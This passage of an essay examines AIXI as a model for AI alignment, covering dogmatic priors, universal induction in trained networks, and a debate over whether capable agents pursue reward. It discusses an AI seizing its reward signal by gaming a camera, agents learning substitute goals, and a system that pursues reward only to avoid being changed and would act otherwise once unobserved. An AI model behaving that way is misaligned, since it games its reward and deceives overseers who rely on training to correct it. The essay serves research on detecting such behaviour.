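|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that treats its actions as evidence works out how likely each universe would be if it pulled the new lever. The weights become 0.0009 for the good universe and 0.01 for the other, so the good universe has only an 8 per cent share and the new lever's expected reward is about 0.07. The agent therefore stays with the old lever, and because both universes predicted that choice equally well, their odds never change. Meulemans and colleagues warn of this kind of trap, in which departing from a policy is evidence of a universe with low reward.

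They also prove that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that, can fail to reach the policy that is best under its own beliefs. A bad choice of universal machine is enough to cause this failure, whichever oracle the machine has, and even if it has none. The result covers Self-AIXI, whose designers had conjectured that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause such failures.

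### The prior of a trained network

Most current AI systems are neural networks without an explicit prior, but to generalize they must still favour some patterns over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. After learning that the function leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, most people would guess that it leaves 0 unchanged too. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Experience with earlier functions helps only if we assume that later functions resemble them.

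Ebtekar and colleagues argue that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and their evidence is suggestive. A disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings compute something a much narrower network could compute, so a random search tends to find simple solutions. Researchers have also trained networks on the output of random programs, and these networks learned to approximate Solomonoff's predictions on new sequences. It is still unknown whether the preference for narrow networks extends to short programs in general and survives practical training methods.

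Their paper also proposes a new way to choose the universal machine. It measures simplicity by the length of a program that can consult everything the observer already has, such as software libraries and a copy of the web. For example, "text of Hamlet" is a short description of the play for an observer who owns a copy. Another predictor can then do much better than the universal one only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data.

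This is a sensible standard for prediction, but it does not protect an agent that acts. The paper scores predictors by log loss, which is −log₂ p bits for an event that the predictor gave probability p. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 leaves the ordinary mixture a twentieth of the weight, so it adds at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, to the total loss over a lifetime. A trained system could predict almost perfectly and still be wrong about every action it never tries.

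A system trained on human text has one advantage over AIXI, since its training data describes the results of many actions it never took. Those reports are good evidence unless the system's prior is dogmatic.

### Whether stronger agents come to resemble AIXI

Cole Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit, in 2026, with Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as founding research scientist. AIXI Labs believes that agents that keep learning from reward over long periods "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. It says this claim needs more rigour, and lists open questions about how agents reason about themselves as they improve and how limited computation affects their preference for simplicity. Wyeth also holds the weaker position, which doesn't depend on convergence, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning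 a superintelligence.

The critic who found it unsurprising that AIXI would seize control of its reward finds it plausible that someone could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but much less clear that the systems companies build form such a series. Developers usually train in short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, after pretraining that makes the system's generalisation easier to predict. The critic expects them to keep doing this because it works, and to adopt longer episodes only if reward still works as a signal of what they want. On this view, developers are selecting for systems that understand the signal.

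In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth accepts that reinforcement learning produces a policy without an explicit plan inside it, so AIXI may overstate how much of a real system's reasoning people can inspect. The discussion under the essay returns to the objection that a trained system need not aim at reward, which the AI safety researcher Alex Turner sums up as "reward is not the optimization target". A reply defending the AIXI view describes three ways in which a system might stop pursuing reward:

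- Deployment differs from training, so whatever the system pursued before no longer makes sense.
- The system comes to see itself differently as it grows more capable, and stops caring about reward.
- The system always pursued a substitute that happened to agree with reward, until circumstances changed.

The reply casts doubt on the last two in particular. Developers reward a capable system across a huge range of tasks, and if something as trivial as a new calendar year could switch its goal, that change should also disrupt its abilities.

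That argument is weaker than it looks, because if a substitute goal has agreed with reward throughout training, the training data give no evidence for one over the other. Which goal the agent learns then depends on its initial bias, as it does when two environments agree on everything an agent has seen. Training usually exposes and corrects failures of ability, but it does not expose a difference between two goals that have always agreed.

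A commenter objects that AIXI has whatever goal its designer writes down, so it can't serve as a model of a system that learns the wrong goal. The reply is that AIXI still has to learn how its rewards arise. A prior that gives too much weight to a bizarre explanation of those rewards could make AIXI behave much like a system with the wrong goal, even though it is maximising expected reward exactly.

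### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Deciding between the two sides requires a test in which a system that pursues reward behaves differently from one that pursues what its developers intended. The two behave the same way on ordinary tasks, so good performance there can't settle the question. The camera that films a number on a box provides such a test, because the agent can hold up a card and receive the maximum reward without improving anything. If a series of increasingly capable agents, trained in the usual way over longer and longer tasks, used the card more and more often when nobody would penalise it, that would support AIXI Labs, whereas declining use as they came to understand the developers' purpose would support the critics.

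The critic asks for a series of agents in which each is better than the last at working out and doing what people want, until one suddenly ignores the signal as AIXI would. The series should begin with something like current practice, because people would learn little about the systems they are building from agents designed to ignore human intentions.

Measuring exploration would give a more quantitative test of whether an agent plans like AIXI. In the two-lever example, the threshold probability at which AIXI starts to test the new lever falls as AIXI becomes more patient. Experimenters could tell a trained agent the odds, vary how long it has left to act, and see whether its threshold falls in the same way as the time increases. If the threshold hardly moved, that would be evidence against the agent planning like AIXI, even if it predicted its rewards well.

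Even a clear result would leave open the possibility that the system pursues reward only to keep its developers from changing it, and would act on another goal once they no longer could. Such a system would use the card whenever it thought a reward seeker should, so the experiment would have to include situations in which the system believed its behaviour could not affect its training.
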